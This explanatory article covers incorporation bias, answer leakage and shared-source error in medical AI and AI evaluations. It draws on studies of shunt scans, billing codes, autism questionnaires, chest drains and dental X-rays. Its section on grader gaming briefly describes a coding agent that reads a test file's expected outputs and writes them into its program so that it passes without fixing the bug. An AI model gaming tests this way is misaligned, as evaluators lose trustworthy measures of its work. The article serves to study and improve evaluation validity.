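# Incorporation bias in AI evaluations: when the answer leaks into the input

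## What is incorporation bias, and which form of it affects AI evaluations?

Incorporation bias is an error in studies of diagnostic test accuracy. It arises when a test's result is not independent of the final diagnosis that researchers use to judge whether the result is right. This usually makes the test look more accurate than it is. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests had proved worthless after an optimistic introduction. One of the two causes they named was a failure to keep the reading of the test separate from the diagnosis.

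An AI evaluation is designed much like a diagnostic study. The evaluator gives a model a set of tasks and compares its outputs with answers set beforehand. Sometimes one of those answers, or a strong cue to it, appears in a patient record, question, image, file or web page that the model can read during the test. The score then partly measures the model's ability to find and repeat the answer. Medical researchers have studied faults of this kind for decades and have more precise terms for them than AI researchers do. Their strict definition of incorporation bias does not cover a model that reads a leaked answer.

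### The shunt study

Some children cannot drain the fluid that collects in and around the brain, so surgeons fit them with a shunt, a tube that carries the fluid away, usually into the abdomen. If the shunt blocks or comes apart, the pressure inside the skull can become life-threatening. *Test characteristics of neuroimaging in the emergency department evaluation of children* (Mater, Shroff and colleagues, 2008) examined how reliably scans detect a failing shunt, using records of 437 emergency visits by 280 children in 2001 and 2002. In 386 of those visits, the child had a CT scan of the head, where a failing shunt should appear as enlarged fluid spaces in the brain.

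The CT scan is the index test, meaning the test whose accuracy the study measures. The researchers also needed a reference standard, a method for determining which children really had a failing shunt. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, list another test, a tissue sample, an autopsy, the patient's later course and an expert's opinion as possible reference standards. There was no generally accepted standard for shunt failure, so Mater and colleagues used the neurosurgeon's decision. They counted a shunt as failed if the surgeon operated to revise it, and as working otherwise.

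By that standard, 131 of the scanned cases were failures, and the scan was abnormal in 80 of them. Its sensitivity, the proportion of true cases that a test detects, was 61.0%. The scan was normal in 211 of the other 255 cases, so its specificity, the proportion of non-cases that test negative, was 82.7%.

The surgeons had seen the scans before they decided whether to operate. Suppose a child's shunt works but the scan looks alarming, and the surgeon operates because of it. The study then records a failed shunt and counts the scan's false alarm as a correct detection. If the shunt is blocked but the scan looks reassuring, and the surgeon therefore holds off, the study records a working shunt and counts the scan's miss as a correct all-clear. In both cases the scan's error makes the reference standard wrong too, so the study doesn't count it as an error.

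Mater and colleagues acknowledged this, and it barely weakens their conclusion that scans miss too many failing shunts. If the dependence between scan and diagnosis made the scans look more sensitive than they are, they miss even more failing shunts than the study found, and the advice to consult a neurosurgeon despite a normal scan still holds. In a commentary in the same issue of the journal, Worster and Carpenter conclude that this bias matters most when a study reports excellent accuracy. Likewise, when an AI model has the answer in its input, a low score still shows poor performance, but a high score needs checking.

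A specialist in children's brain imaging reread every film for the study without knowing the outcomes or the earlier reports, so the diagnosis could not influence this reading of the scans. The scans did influence the surgeons, but only indirectly, because the surgeons had typically worked from a general radiologist's report on the same films.

### Three ways to lose independence

Strict incorporation bias occurs when the index test's result helps establish the final diagnosis. This definition comes from *Updating QUADAS*, by Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, the evidence review behind the second version of a checklist for judging diagnostic studies. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* (Newman and Kohn, 2020) gives an example. A common reference standard for acute pancreatitis requires at least two of three features, one of which is a high blood level of the enzyme amylase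 or lipase. When a researcher evaluates the enzyme test against that standard, a patient with a high reading needs only one further feature to count as ill, while a patient with a normal reading needs both of the others.

Review bias occurs when someone interprets one of the two tests knowing the result of the other, and that knowledge influences the interpretation. Whiting and colleagues distinguish two directions. In diagnostic review bias, the people who decide the reference result know the index result. The shunt surgeons did, which is why their case borders on strict incorporation. In test review bias, the people who read the index test know the reference result. Worster and Carpenter give the example of the electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors are much more likely to find signs of poor blood supply on it when they know that the patient's blood contains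 raised troponin, a marker of heart damage.

Shared-source error can occur even when no information passes between the test and the reference. Both go wrong on the same cases because both depend on the same image, record, sample or underlying weakness. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, work through a study of whooping cough in 212 patients with severe coughing fits. Blood tests, bacterial culture and a genetic test together identified 27 real infections. Culture, the traditional reference standard, caught only 8 of them. The genetic test caught 10, so its true sensitivity was 37%. But 5 of those 10 were also caught by culture, so a researcher who used culture as the reference would have reported a sensitivity of 5 out of 8, or 62.5%. If the two tests had failed independently, they would have caught only about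 3 infections in common, and the reported sensitivity would have been about right.

An imperfect reference standard can make a test look more accurate than it is when the two tend to make the same errors. When their errors are unrelated, Kohn and colleagues note, measured sensitivity and specificity are both too low, because the test is marked wrong when it is right and the reference is wrong. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test with a true sensitivity of 80% is checked against a reference that detects only half of the real cases. If the two err independently among the sick, the test's measured sensitivity is still 80%. With a moderate correlation of 0.4 between them, it rises to 96%.

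AI systems that learn from human labels are prone to this. Newman and Kohn discuss a contest in which algorithms looked for breast cancer cells on slides of lymph nodes. The best algorithm scored 0.994 at ranking the slides, where 1 is perfect. But the reference depended partly on the judgement of human pathologists, and the labels on the training slides would have contained the same kind of human error. Some of the agreement between the algorithm and the reference could therefore be shared error. The same could be true of dental AI when the labels come from a dentist's reading of the same X-ray that the model is given. Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, describe agreement with such labels as agreement with a "noisy rater".

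### The same inflation from opposite directions

A small calculation shows how strict incorporation differs from test review bias. Suppose 100 people are sick and 100 are healthy, and a test has a true sensitivity of 70% and a true specificity of 80%. It flags 70 of the sick and misses 30, and it clears 80 of the healthy and wrongly flags 20.

If the reference standard now copies the test in a random 30% of cases and is correct in the rest, its labels change only where the test was wrong. Of the 30 misses, 9 become "healthy" in the reference and count as correctly cleared. Of the 20 false alarms, 6 become "sick" and count as correctly flagged. The reference now labels 97 people as sick, of whom the test flagged 76, and 103 as healthy, of whom it cleared 89.

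In the reverse case, the reference is always correct, and the person reading the test copies it in a random 30% of cases. Nine of the misses become detections and six of the false alarms become all-clears, while the numbers of sick and healthy people stay at 100 each.

| | No copying | Reference copies test in 30% of cases | Test copies reference in 30% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick, according to the reference | 100 | 97 | 100 |
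| Flagged by the test among them | 70 | 76 | 79 |
| Healthy, according to the reference | 100 | 103 | 100 |
| Cleared by the test among them | 80 | 89 | 86 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 70% | 78.4% | 79% |
| Apparent specificity | 80% | 86.4% | 86% |
| Apparent share correct | 75% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

The bottom row is the same in both directions because copying can only remove disagreements, and it removes each one with the same probability whichever side copies. If the true share of correct results is *a* and the copying rate is *c*, the apparent share is *a* + *c*(1 − *a*), here 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25. A reader therefore can't tell from the final score alone which side copied.

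When the condition is rare, though, the two directions of copying can have different effects on sensitivity and specificity. With 20 sick and 180 healthy people and the same test, apparent sensitivity is still 79% when the reader copies the reference, but 85.5% when the reference copies the test. False alarms now far outnumber true detections, and each false alarm that the reference copies is counted as a sick person the test correctly detected.

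These errors differ more in their remedies than in the scores they produce. If the test results influenced the reference diagnoses, the results are sound but the diagnoses are not, so researchers can have someone who never saw the results diagnose the patients again, then rescore the original results. If the diagnoses influenced the test results, new diagnoses won't help because the original ones were sound, and researchers have to rerun the test with the diagnoses hidden. Testing before anyone makes a diagnosis can guarantee this. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study of bladder tumours in which radiologists performed and interpreted a virtual CT examination before anyone carried out the real one, so they couldn't have known its result. Neither blinding nor ordering corrects shared-source error; researchers need a reference from a different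 source.

The amount of copying in real medical studies is uncertain. *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues, 2006) compared diagnostic odds ratios across 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. This ratio is the odds of a positive result among the sick divided by the odds among the healthy. In the 24 studies where the index test formed part of the reference, it was 1.4 times as high as in the others, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a large one. In studies where the people judging the index test or the reference knew the other's result, the factor was 1.1, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.6. In the example above, a 30% copying rate multiplies the odds ratio by about 2.5, and a rate of roughly 12% would multiply it by 1.4.

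The reviews that Whiting and colleagues collected are no more decisive. Of the five that looked at test review bias in particular, three found no effect, one found higher sensitivity and overall accuracy, and one found lower sensitivity. These mixed results are not reassuring when the reader is a machine. A radiologist who knows the diagnosis still looks at the scan and may be swayed only a little, but a model that finds the answer in its input can copy it every time and get a perfect score on any test.

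### What the terms mean for an AI evaluation

In an AI evaluation, the index test is the model, along with any instructions and tools the evaluator gives it. The reference standard is whatever determines the correct answer, such as an answer key, labels, or, for programming tasks, tests that the finished code must pass. The input replaces the patient or the scan, and includes everything the model can read while it works. For yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will develop sepsis, sensitivity and specificity apply unchanged. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks developers use to compare models, report only the share of correct answers.

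The grader, the program that compares the model's output with the reference, has no real counterpart in the shunt study. There, the comparison was a count of cases in a table, and a CT scan could not interfere with the counting. In AI evaluations, the comparison is often done by software that has its own weaknesses. According to *Background*, part of a write-up on cheating in evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), both the tasks and the scoring functions have to capture what the evaluator intended.

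If the model is the index test and the answer key is the reference standard, a model that reads a leaked answer is a case of test review bias, because the result of the reference standard is known during the index test. Strict incorporation bias would instead require the model's output to influence the answer key, for example if annotators saw the model's suggestions while writing the labels.

Some sources do support the looser use of the name. Worster and Carpenter say incorporation bias arises when the test helps to determine the reference or when the reference helps to determine the test's result. Kohn and colleagues count review bias as part of incorporation bias, although they are referring to experts who settle the diagnosis while knowing the index test's result. A footnote in Newman and Kohn's textbook chapter adds that the people who perform the index test must also be blind to the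 reference. Other sources separate these faults. *Evaluation of QUADAS* (Whiting, Weswood and colleagues, 2006) lists separate checklist questions for incorporation bias and for each direction of review bias, and Pavlou and colleagues also discuss the three under separate headings. The Catalog of Bias classifies incorporation bias as a kind of verification bias, a term that most of the other sources reserve for studies that check only some cases against the reference, or check different cases by different standards.

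Usage is therefore unsettled, and there is a practical case for one broad term, because the faults all involve an improper dependence between test and reference, and you can't tell from a score alone which kind is present. In the loose sense, "incorporation bias" covers any such dependence. The narrow sense needs to be called "strict incorporation bias", since anyone repairing an evaluation has to know which sense is meant.

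### Leaked answers, remembered answers and fooled graders

Answer leakage occurs when something the model can read at test time contains the answer or a strong cue to it. The nearest official term is "solution contamination", which comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for CAISI, Hamin and Edelman use the term for cases where a model accesses information that improperly reveals the solution to a task.

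Almost everything in a good input helps towards the answer, so evaluators need a way to tell which help is improper. CAISI's criterion is that the information goes beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the real setting that the test imitates. For example, a programmer fixing a bug cannot look up how a colleague will fix it next month, so a model tested on that bug should not see the later fix. Medicine has a similar rule. Reviewers use the original QUADAS checklist to check whether the people interpreting a test had the same clinical data that they would have in practice. A diagnostic model can be given a referral letter containing a family doctor's suspicion, since the letter exists before the diagnosis, but not a discharge summary that names the disease if the model is meant to work on the day of admission.

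Leakage in this sense does not imply misconduct. NIST argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, not on whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. If a patient record still contains the diagnosis, a model that only reads its input gets a score as unreliable as if it had searched for the answer.

Training contamination is a different fault with a similar result. The test questions or their answers were in the model's training data, and the model can recall them. The clinical equivalent would be a radiologist who saw the same patient's scan and outcome in a textbook last year. CAISI distinguishes the two by when they happen. Solution contamination happens during the evaluation, and it can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model and so can't have been memorized. A published worked solution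 to a benchmark task can cause both, because it may enter the next model's training data, or an existing model with web access may open it during the test.

The two problems need different precautions. Evaluators can counter training contamination by keeping test data secret, as NIST does in a testing programme announced in July 2026 that uses datasets developers cannot access, according to the PYMNTS article *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A secret record can still contain the diagnosis, and removing it from the record doesn't help if the model has already memorised the answer.

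In grader gaming, the model passes the grader without doing the task or having the solution. CAISI attributes this to a gap between what an evaluator wants and what the grader checks. For example, the evaluator may want the model to fix a bug, while the grader checks whether the code passes certain tests. A model may find a way to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Gaming and leakage can overlap. A coding agent that opens the test file, reads the expected outputs and writes them into its program has both used a leaked answer and gamed the grader.

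Leakage can involve exposure (the model could reach the answer), use (the model took it) or dependence (the model would have failed without it). Finding an answer within the model's reach establishes only exposure. The model may never open the folder that holds the solution, or may open the file only after it has worked the problem out. The leak turns a wrong answer into a right one only when the model depends on it. In the example with 200 people, copying applied to 60 results on average but changed only 15 of them, because the other 45 were already correct.

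## How does the diagnosis get into the data given to medical AI?

Hospital staff add to a patient's record during a stay and for some time after it, but researchers usually train and test medical AI on the finished record. If the patient had a stroke and died, the finished record contains the stroke, the death and the decisions that followed from both. A diagnosis or outcome can reach a model through entries staff made after the event, measurements also used to assign the label, notes that already name the disease, and visible traces of treatment in an image.

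### Billing codes from after discharge

Hospitals summarise each stay in codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing. They can revise the codes during the stay and finalise them only after discharge. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave these codes to models predicting whether a patient would die during the same stay.

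The records came from MIMIC-IV, a public, anonymised database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It covers people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. The study included 180,640 patients and 422,534 admissions, of which 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. Ramadan and colleagues trained three common types of model (logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost) and tested them on later admissions of patients who did not appear in the training data. The models received only the codes, without blood pressure readings, laboratory results or medication lists.

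All three models predicted death extremely well. The study measured them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The logistic regression reached 0.976, XGBoost 0.973 and the random forest 0.971. Published models that used the same database and many more kinds of information had done worse.

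The most influential codes explain why. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, a code for a palliative care encounter by 98, and a code for brain death by 113 (a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 948). The random forest relied most on palliative care, and XGBoost on a do-not-resuscitate order. A code for brain death gives the model the outcome directly. Codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders are a little different, because they record decisions that doctors and families often make when they already expect the patient to die.

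Some codes leak the outcome in less obvious ways. A superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input to XGBoost, although a scratched eye has little to do with survival. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians take the trouble to document such minor problems when a patient is fairly stable, so the code indicates a low risk of death. If they are right, a researcher can't fix the data just by deleting codes that look suspicious.

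The experiment shows that a model can reach a very high score using information that is partly useless at the bedside, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.97 is due to leakage. Some codes describe chronic conditions, such as diabetes, that doctors knew about on the first day, and the study has no comparison model restricted to those codes.

Ramadan and colleagues then looked at how often other researchers use such codes. They searched Google Scholar for prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor MIMIC-III and took the 100 with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted something that would happen during the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40.2%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs, even though the documentation of both databases warns against it.

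That 40.2% applies to well-cited papers on one hospital's data. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that private datasets, which outsiders can't inspect, are at least as bad, but they acknowledge that they have no evidence. They also did not retrain the 37 models without the codes, so the review doesn't show how much the codes helped. A model that predicts kidney failure may gain a lot from a code for dialysis and nothing from a code for a broken arm.

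### Questionnaires that define the label

Two public datasets for autism screening have a different problem. One covers 1,054 toddlers whose parents answered a ten-item questionnaire, the Q-CHAT-10. The other covers 6,075 older children, adolescents and adults, with answers to a similar questionnaire, the AQ-10. Both also record age, sex, jaundice at birth, family history of autism, and a label for whether the person has autistic traits. Several research groups have trained models on these data and reported accuracies above 95%.

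*Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) compares the labels in two datasets with the questionnaire scores. In the toddler data, all 728 children with a total score above 3 have a positive label, and all 326 others have a negative one. The label is the result of the questionnaire and doesn't draw on a clinician's diagnosis. In the other dataset, nobody with a total below 6 has a positive label, but 1,076 of the 2,880 people with 6 or more have a negative one.

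Ben Ammar and Karamti merged the datasets and trained models on different sets of inputs, with these results for the best or main model in each setting:

| Inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total score, ten answers and personal details | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and personal details | 0.946 |
| Personal details only | 0.766 |
| Personal details only, older children and adults | 0.733 |
| Personal details only, toddlers | 0.615 |
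| Personal details without age | 0.536 |

The perfect result in the top row suggests that the total score determines the label in the older group too. If the real cut-off for that group is 7 rather than 6, the 1,076 exceptions are the people who scored exactly 6. Removing the total score makes little difference because a model can learn to add up the ten answers, at least approximately.

Even the 0.766 is too high, because age indicates which dataset a person came from, and about 69% of the toddlers have a positive label, compared with about 30% of the older group. A model can rank people fairly well from that difference alone. Within each dataset, the personal details predict less, and without age they predict almost nothing.

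This comes close to strict incorporation bias, except that the model's inputs determine the reference, rather than its output. The enzyme test was only part of the definition of pancreatitis, but here the questionnaire is the whole definition. Removing the questionnaire from the model's inputs shows how large the problem is, but it doesn't produce a useful model. A better remedy is to use clinicians' independent diagnoses as the reference standard, which makes the same ten answers a reasonable input. Ben Ammar and Karamti point to recent work that validates questionnaire-based models in this way. They also warn of the same circularity wherever a fixed rule generates the label, as with depression questionnaires that have a cut-off or liver-disease scores calculated from blood tests.

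### Diagnoses already in the notes

Doctors write down what they suspect and what colleagues have told them, and a language model can read all of it. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed to control what a model can learn this way. It uses 154,834 emergency department visits from MIMIC-IV that ended in hospital admission. The model has to list the patient's diagnoses in its own words.

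The first safeguard is to limit the input to records dated at or before the time of admission, such as the patient's complaint, vital signs, home medications, laboratory results, ECGs, radiology findings and medical history. The second is to use the diagnoses billed for the emergency visit as labels rather than the discharge diagnoses, which may reflect weeks of further tests.

Hospitals code emergency diagnoses in retrospect too, so some of them still depend on later information. Li and colleagues therefore had a language model check each of the 242,729 recorded diagnoses against the admission data. It classed 32.7% as supported by a specific finding, such as a scan or blood test, and 37.0% as partially supported by indirect evidence, such as a related home medication. It classed 30.4% as unsupported, for example because they rested on a bacterial culture that came back later. The main score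 counts only supported diagnoses, so a model doesn't lose points for missing those that depend on later information. The sorting is imperfect. When four clinicians checked a sample of 1,000 visits, at least three of them agreed with it in 76% of cases.

A cut-off at admission doesn't remove diagnoses made before then. In the sample record that Li and colleagues print, a 60-year-old man arrives with the chief complaint "SAH, Transfer". SAH stands for subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, which is the correct answer. The radiology report in the input also names it. A model can therefore get full marks by copying the diagnosis, even though none of this information comes from after the cut-off.

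Li and colleagues divided the supported diagnoses into those stated in the input and those that a reader has to infer. They counted a diagnosis as stated if the input contained its full title or every content word of the title. By this test 43% were stated, but the true share is higher because the test misses paraphrases. Models without special training found 37% to 65% of the stated diagnoses but only 3% to 31% of the unstated ones. A small model that Li and colleagues trained on the benchmark found 74% of the stated diagnoses and 56% of the unstated ones.

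A clinician who worked from the same records found 45% of the stated diagnoses and 48% of the unstated ones, which suggests that much of the models' gap comes from reliance on wording rather than from unstated diagnoses being harder. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper also reports that Claude Opus 4.8 found 83% of all supported diagnoses, which is impossible if no untrained model found more than 65% of either kind. The two analyses presumably counted matches differently or used different samples.

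Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested more directly what models do with a stated diagnosis by inserting one. For 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, they had a language model reword a passage in the record and then add a diagnosis that was absent from the rest of it. The diagnosis was phrased as a possibility that nobody had confirmed or ruled out. Other models summarized the hospital stay from each version. If the diagnosis appeared only in the summary of the altered record, the insertion had caused it to appear there.

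With the main model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, this happened in 24.6% of cases when the inserted diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main disease, and in 16.1% when it does not. Across all six models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility, and at most 0.6% presented it as confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality barely changed, so they would not have revealed the problem.

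A clinician on the team reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that only 14 of the insertions were really unsupported by the record, so some of the "false" diagnoses were reasonable guesses. Seven of those 14 reappeared in the summary, and the clinician thought that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. (The sample deliberately included many cases of copying, so the rate of seven in 14 says nothing about how common it is.)

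In most cases, then, the models did not repeat a lone tentative remark. But they were summarising a long record, and a diagnosis in the input is much more relevant when the task is to give one. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave 21 configurations of eight models each case on its own, and then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and proposed next steps. They still instructed the models to do their own analysis.

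When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average. The gain ranged from 9.2 points for one version of Gemini 3 Pro to 44.2 for a version of Qwen3. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and 29.8 points less often for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and within the GPT-5 family the drop was already smaller when the model reasoned more before answering.

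Lopez and colleagues can't tell how much of the gain came from copying and how much came from better reasoning prompted by a good list. The distinction hardly matters for a benchmark's validity. If the notes in a test set usually name the right disease, the score overstates how well a model would diagnose patients no doctor has assessed yet, possibly by tens of points for some models.

### Chest drains and ink marks

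In a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. Research collections of X-rays come from routine care, so many of their images of collapsed lungs were taken after doctors had diagnosed the condition and begun treatment. A model trained on these images can learn to identify a collapsed lung by detecting the tube.

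*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (Graf, Sitek and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attempt to deal with this. The researchers built a system that detected both the collapsed lung and the chest tube, and reported that, unlike earlier systems, it performed about as well on x-rays without tubes as on those with them. They wanted to find collapses that radiologists had missed. Those patients have no tube because nobody has noticed the collapse, so a model that depends on tubes fails where it would help most.

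Reporting results separately for patients with and without drains shows that a classifier's overall score can overstate its performance on untreated patients. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a classifier had an AUROC of 0.81 overall, 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without. The paper cites an earlier study of another X-ray collection in which the corresponding figures were 0.87, 0.94 and 0.77.

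These gaps don't prove that the classifiers relied on the drain, because doctors are more likely to drain a large collapse, which is also easier to see. Images of patients without a collapsed lung offer a better test, since relying on a drain in those images can only make a model less accurate. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. On images without a collapse, the model's confidence that a lung had collapsed was higher when a drain was present, though it stayed below 0.25. On images of real collapses, confidence was between 0.35 and 0.41.

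Other recent work treats drains as a standard test case for methods meant to correct shortcuts. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) uses training sets deliberately built so that 75% of the collapsed lungs come with a drain. Two widely used collections, CheXpert and NIH ChestX-ray14, still do not come with labels for drains, so the researchers had to train a second model to find the drains in CheXpert. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) did the same for the NIH images. Anyone who wants to report a score for patients without drains has to detect the drains first, and any mistakes the detector makes carry over into the score. When the disease labels come from a radiologist's reading of the same image, shared-source error is a further concern.

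Ink marks beside moles are similar, but they reflect a doctor's suspicion rather than treatment. Doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a mole that they plan to remove. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a 2021 paper on skin cancer classifiers, cites a study in which a model rated several harmless moles as more dangerous when they had marks beside them, and its specificity fell significantly. In a test set where most marked moles are cancerous, rating marked moles as more dangerous would raise the model's score.

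The 2021 paper did not exclude marked images from its own data. It argued that the marks probably mattered less there because every lesion was a melanoma that needed surgery, and the model only had to tell invasive melanomas from those confined to the top layer of skin. It conceded that doctors might mark thicker, more suspicious melanomas more often.

### When an earlier diagnosis is a fair input

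Doctors also start with information from a patient's record, such as a diabetes diagnosis, and they often read a colleague's opinion before forming their own. A test that hid all this from a model would be strange, and for some purposes it would make the model look worse than it is.

Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, show how valuable legitimate patient history can be. They studied 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients, labelled for eight conditions. They measured performance by F2, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, giving more weight to sensitivity. Calling every patient ill scored 0.291. The best model that used the X-rays and the collection's other patient data scored 0.318. A rule that predicted a disease whenever the hospital had coded it in an earlier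 admission scored 0.385, and a model trained on age and earlier diagnoses scored 0.439. Hospitals fail to record many diagnoses, so a complete history might do better.

All of that information existed when the X-ray was taken, but some of the collection's original labels came from later. Whoever compiled it had copied the labels from one admission to all of a patient's X-rays, so 32.0% of the images carried labels from a later admission. Each patient also had only one set of vital signs and blood results. When images of the same patient fell into both the training and the test data, a model could use these measurements to identify the patient and repeat the label. In an initial run, the best models scored 0.737, and a lookup table that only matched the measurements scored 0.717. On patients who were not in the training data, models that used the measurements scored 0.322, slightly below the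 0.335 for labelling everyone ill.

Whether a fact is a fair input or a leak depends on when someone will use the model. A visible drain is a fair input for a model that checks whether a lung has re-expanded after treatment, but a leak for one that looks for unnoticed collapses. "SAH" is a fair input for a model that helps the ward plan care after a transfer, but not for one that decides which patients need an urgent brain scan. In practice, every input must have been available before the decision that the model will inform.

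The rule is hard to apply because hospital data include several kinds of date. In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a blood culture, whose result often arrives more than a day after a nurse draws the blood. If a dataset files the result under the time of the blood draw, a model can receive it a day early. They recommend that researchers date inputs by when the result reached the system, but date outcomes by when the sample was taken, since that is when the patient was ill. For ICD codes, which usually have no timestamp, their cautious option is to treat the codes as unknown until the end of the stay.

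Ramadan and colleagues warn against assuming that diagnoses flagged as "present on admission" are safe to use. Many hospital records include this flag, but coders add it after they have assigned the codes, so it too is a judgement made in hindsight.

In EarlyDx, Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of timestamp affects performance. They had timestamped results by when the test happened, but the reports became readable a median of 1.2 hours later for laboratory tests and 1.8 hours later for radiology. Switching to the later times removed 19.3% of the radiology reports from the input. Their trained model's F1 score, which gives equal weight to sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct, fell modestly, from 0.546 to 0.512.

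The choice of patients can also leak information. Albu and colleagues describe studies that select heart patients by their discharge codes, which aren't available when a patient arrives. Excluding patients who died causes the same problem, because a hospital can't know on the first day who will die. In both cases, every input may date from before the prediction, but the model is still given an easier or different group of patients than it would be in use.

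Checking dates doesn't catch every leak. The toddlers' parents answered the questionnaire before anyone calculated a label from it, so their answers would pass, and the problem shows up only when someone checks how the label was made. The "SAH" in the emergency record would pass too, and it should if the model is used at admission. In that case, it is sensible to leave it in and report results separately for records that state the diagnosis and records that don't, as Li and colleagues did, so that readers can see how much of the score depended on making a diagnosis.

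## What happens when the answer key comes from the same material the model sees?

Researchers can keep every trace of the diagnosis out of a model's input and still overstate the model's accuracy if the people who wrote the answer key worked from that same input. The result is shared-source error. In medical AI, the typical case is an expert who labels the same image the model receives. In tests of language models, another language model often writes the answers or grades the responses.

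### Labels read from the same X-ray

Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root that usually follows an infection. The inflammation destroys bone, and the loss can show up as a dark patch on an X-ray. They read the methods section of each study to see where the labels came from.

Of the 44 studies, 33 used labels that came from people reading the same image the model received. Another used a public dataset that doesn't disclose how its labels were made, so 34 (77%) had no reference known to be independent. Eight (18%) had an independent reference. Five of these checked flat X-rays against cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional dental scan, and one used tissue samples. Two used the outcome of treatment years later, which tests prognosis rather than detection. The last two of the 44 studies combined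 a reading of the image with other information.

Eleven of the 44 studies gave the model a better image, a 3D scan, but none of them had an independent reference. In ten of the eleven, experts labelled the same scan the model received.

The 77% describes only these 44 studies, not the whole field. Alkhattab and Bokhary screened the papers only once, with help from an AI model, but they checked how each reference standard was classified against the sentence that supported the classification.

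Labels made from the same X-ray the model sees are a serious problem here because flat X-rays miss many lesions. In one series of jaws from human cadavers, readers using a single digital X-ray found 27% of the lesions that tissue samples confirmed, while readers using 3D scans found 89%. In living patients, X-rays showed 55% of the lesions visible on a 3D scan. Two specialists who read 1,717 X-rays also disagreed with each other on 22% of the teeth.

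### One product, two references

Alkhattab and Bokhary illustrate the effect with two studies of Diagnocat, a commercial product. *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Periapical Periodontitis* (Issa, Jaber and colleagues, 2023) compared its readings of 20 X-rays with those of an expert and a trainee who read the same X-rays, and reported a sensitivity of 92.3%. *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs* (Allihaibi, Koller and Mannocci, 2025) compared its readings with 3D scans of 339 teeth, read by two specialists who hadn't seen the X-ray results, and found a sensitivity of 47.9%.

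Alkhattab and Bokhary caution that the studies also differ in size, design, patients and testing conditions, so the gap can't be attributed to the reference alone. The higher figure is also very imprecise. It represents 12 of 13 diseased teeth, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 99%.

The second study allows a fairer comparison, because two other specialists read the same flat X-rays that Diagnocat received. The published totals are enough to reconstruct how all the results overlap:

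| Who flagged the tooth from the X-ray | Lesion on the 3D scan | No lesion on the 3D scan |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists and Diagnocat | 57 | 0 |
| Specialists only | 22 | 5 |
| Diagnocat only | 1 | 10 |
| Neither | 41 | 203 |

Diagnocat found 58 of 121 lesions (47.9%) when the 3D scans were the reference. It would have found 57 of 84 (67.9%) if the reference had been the specialists' reading of the X-rays. The teeth and the outputs are the same in both comparisons, so the choice of reference alone adds 20 points. The two published figures are 44 points apart, and the rest of that gap must have other causes, such as different patients, different readers or chance.

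The table also shows that Diagnocat missed 41 of the 42 lesions that the specialists missed. Allihaibi and colleagues suggest that Diagnocat learned from X-rays annotated by experts and so inherited the experts' limitations.

### From agreement to accuracy

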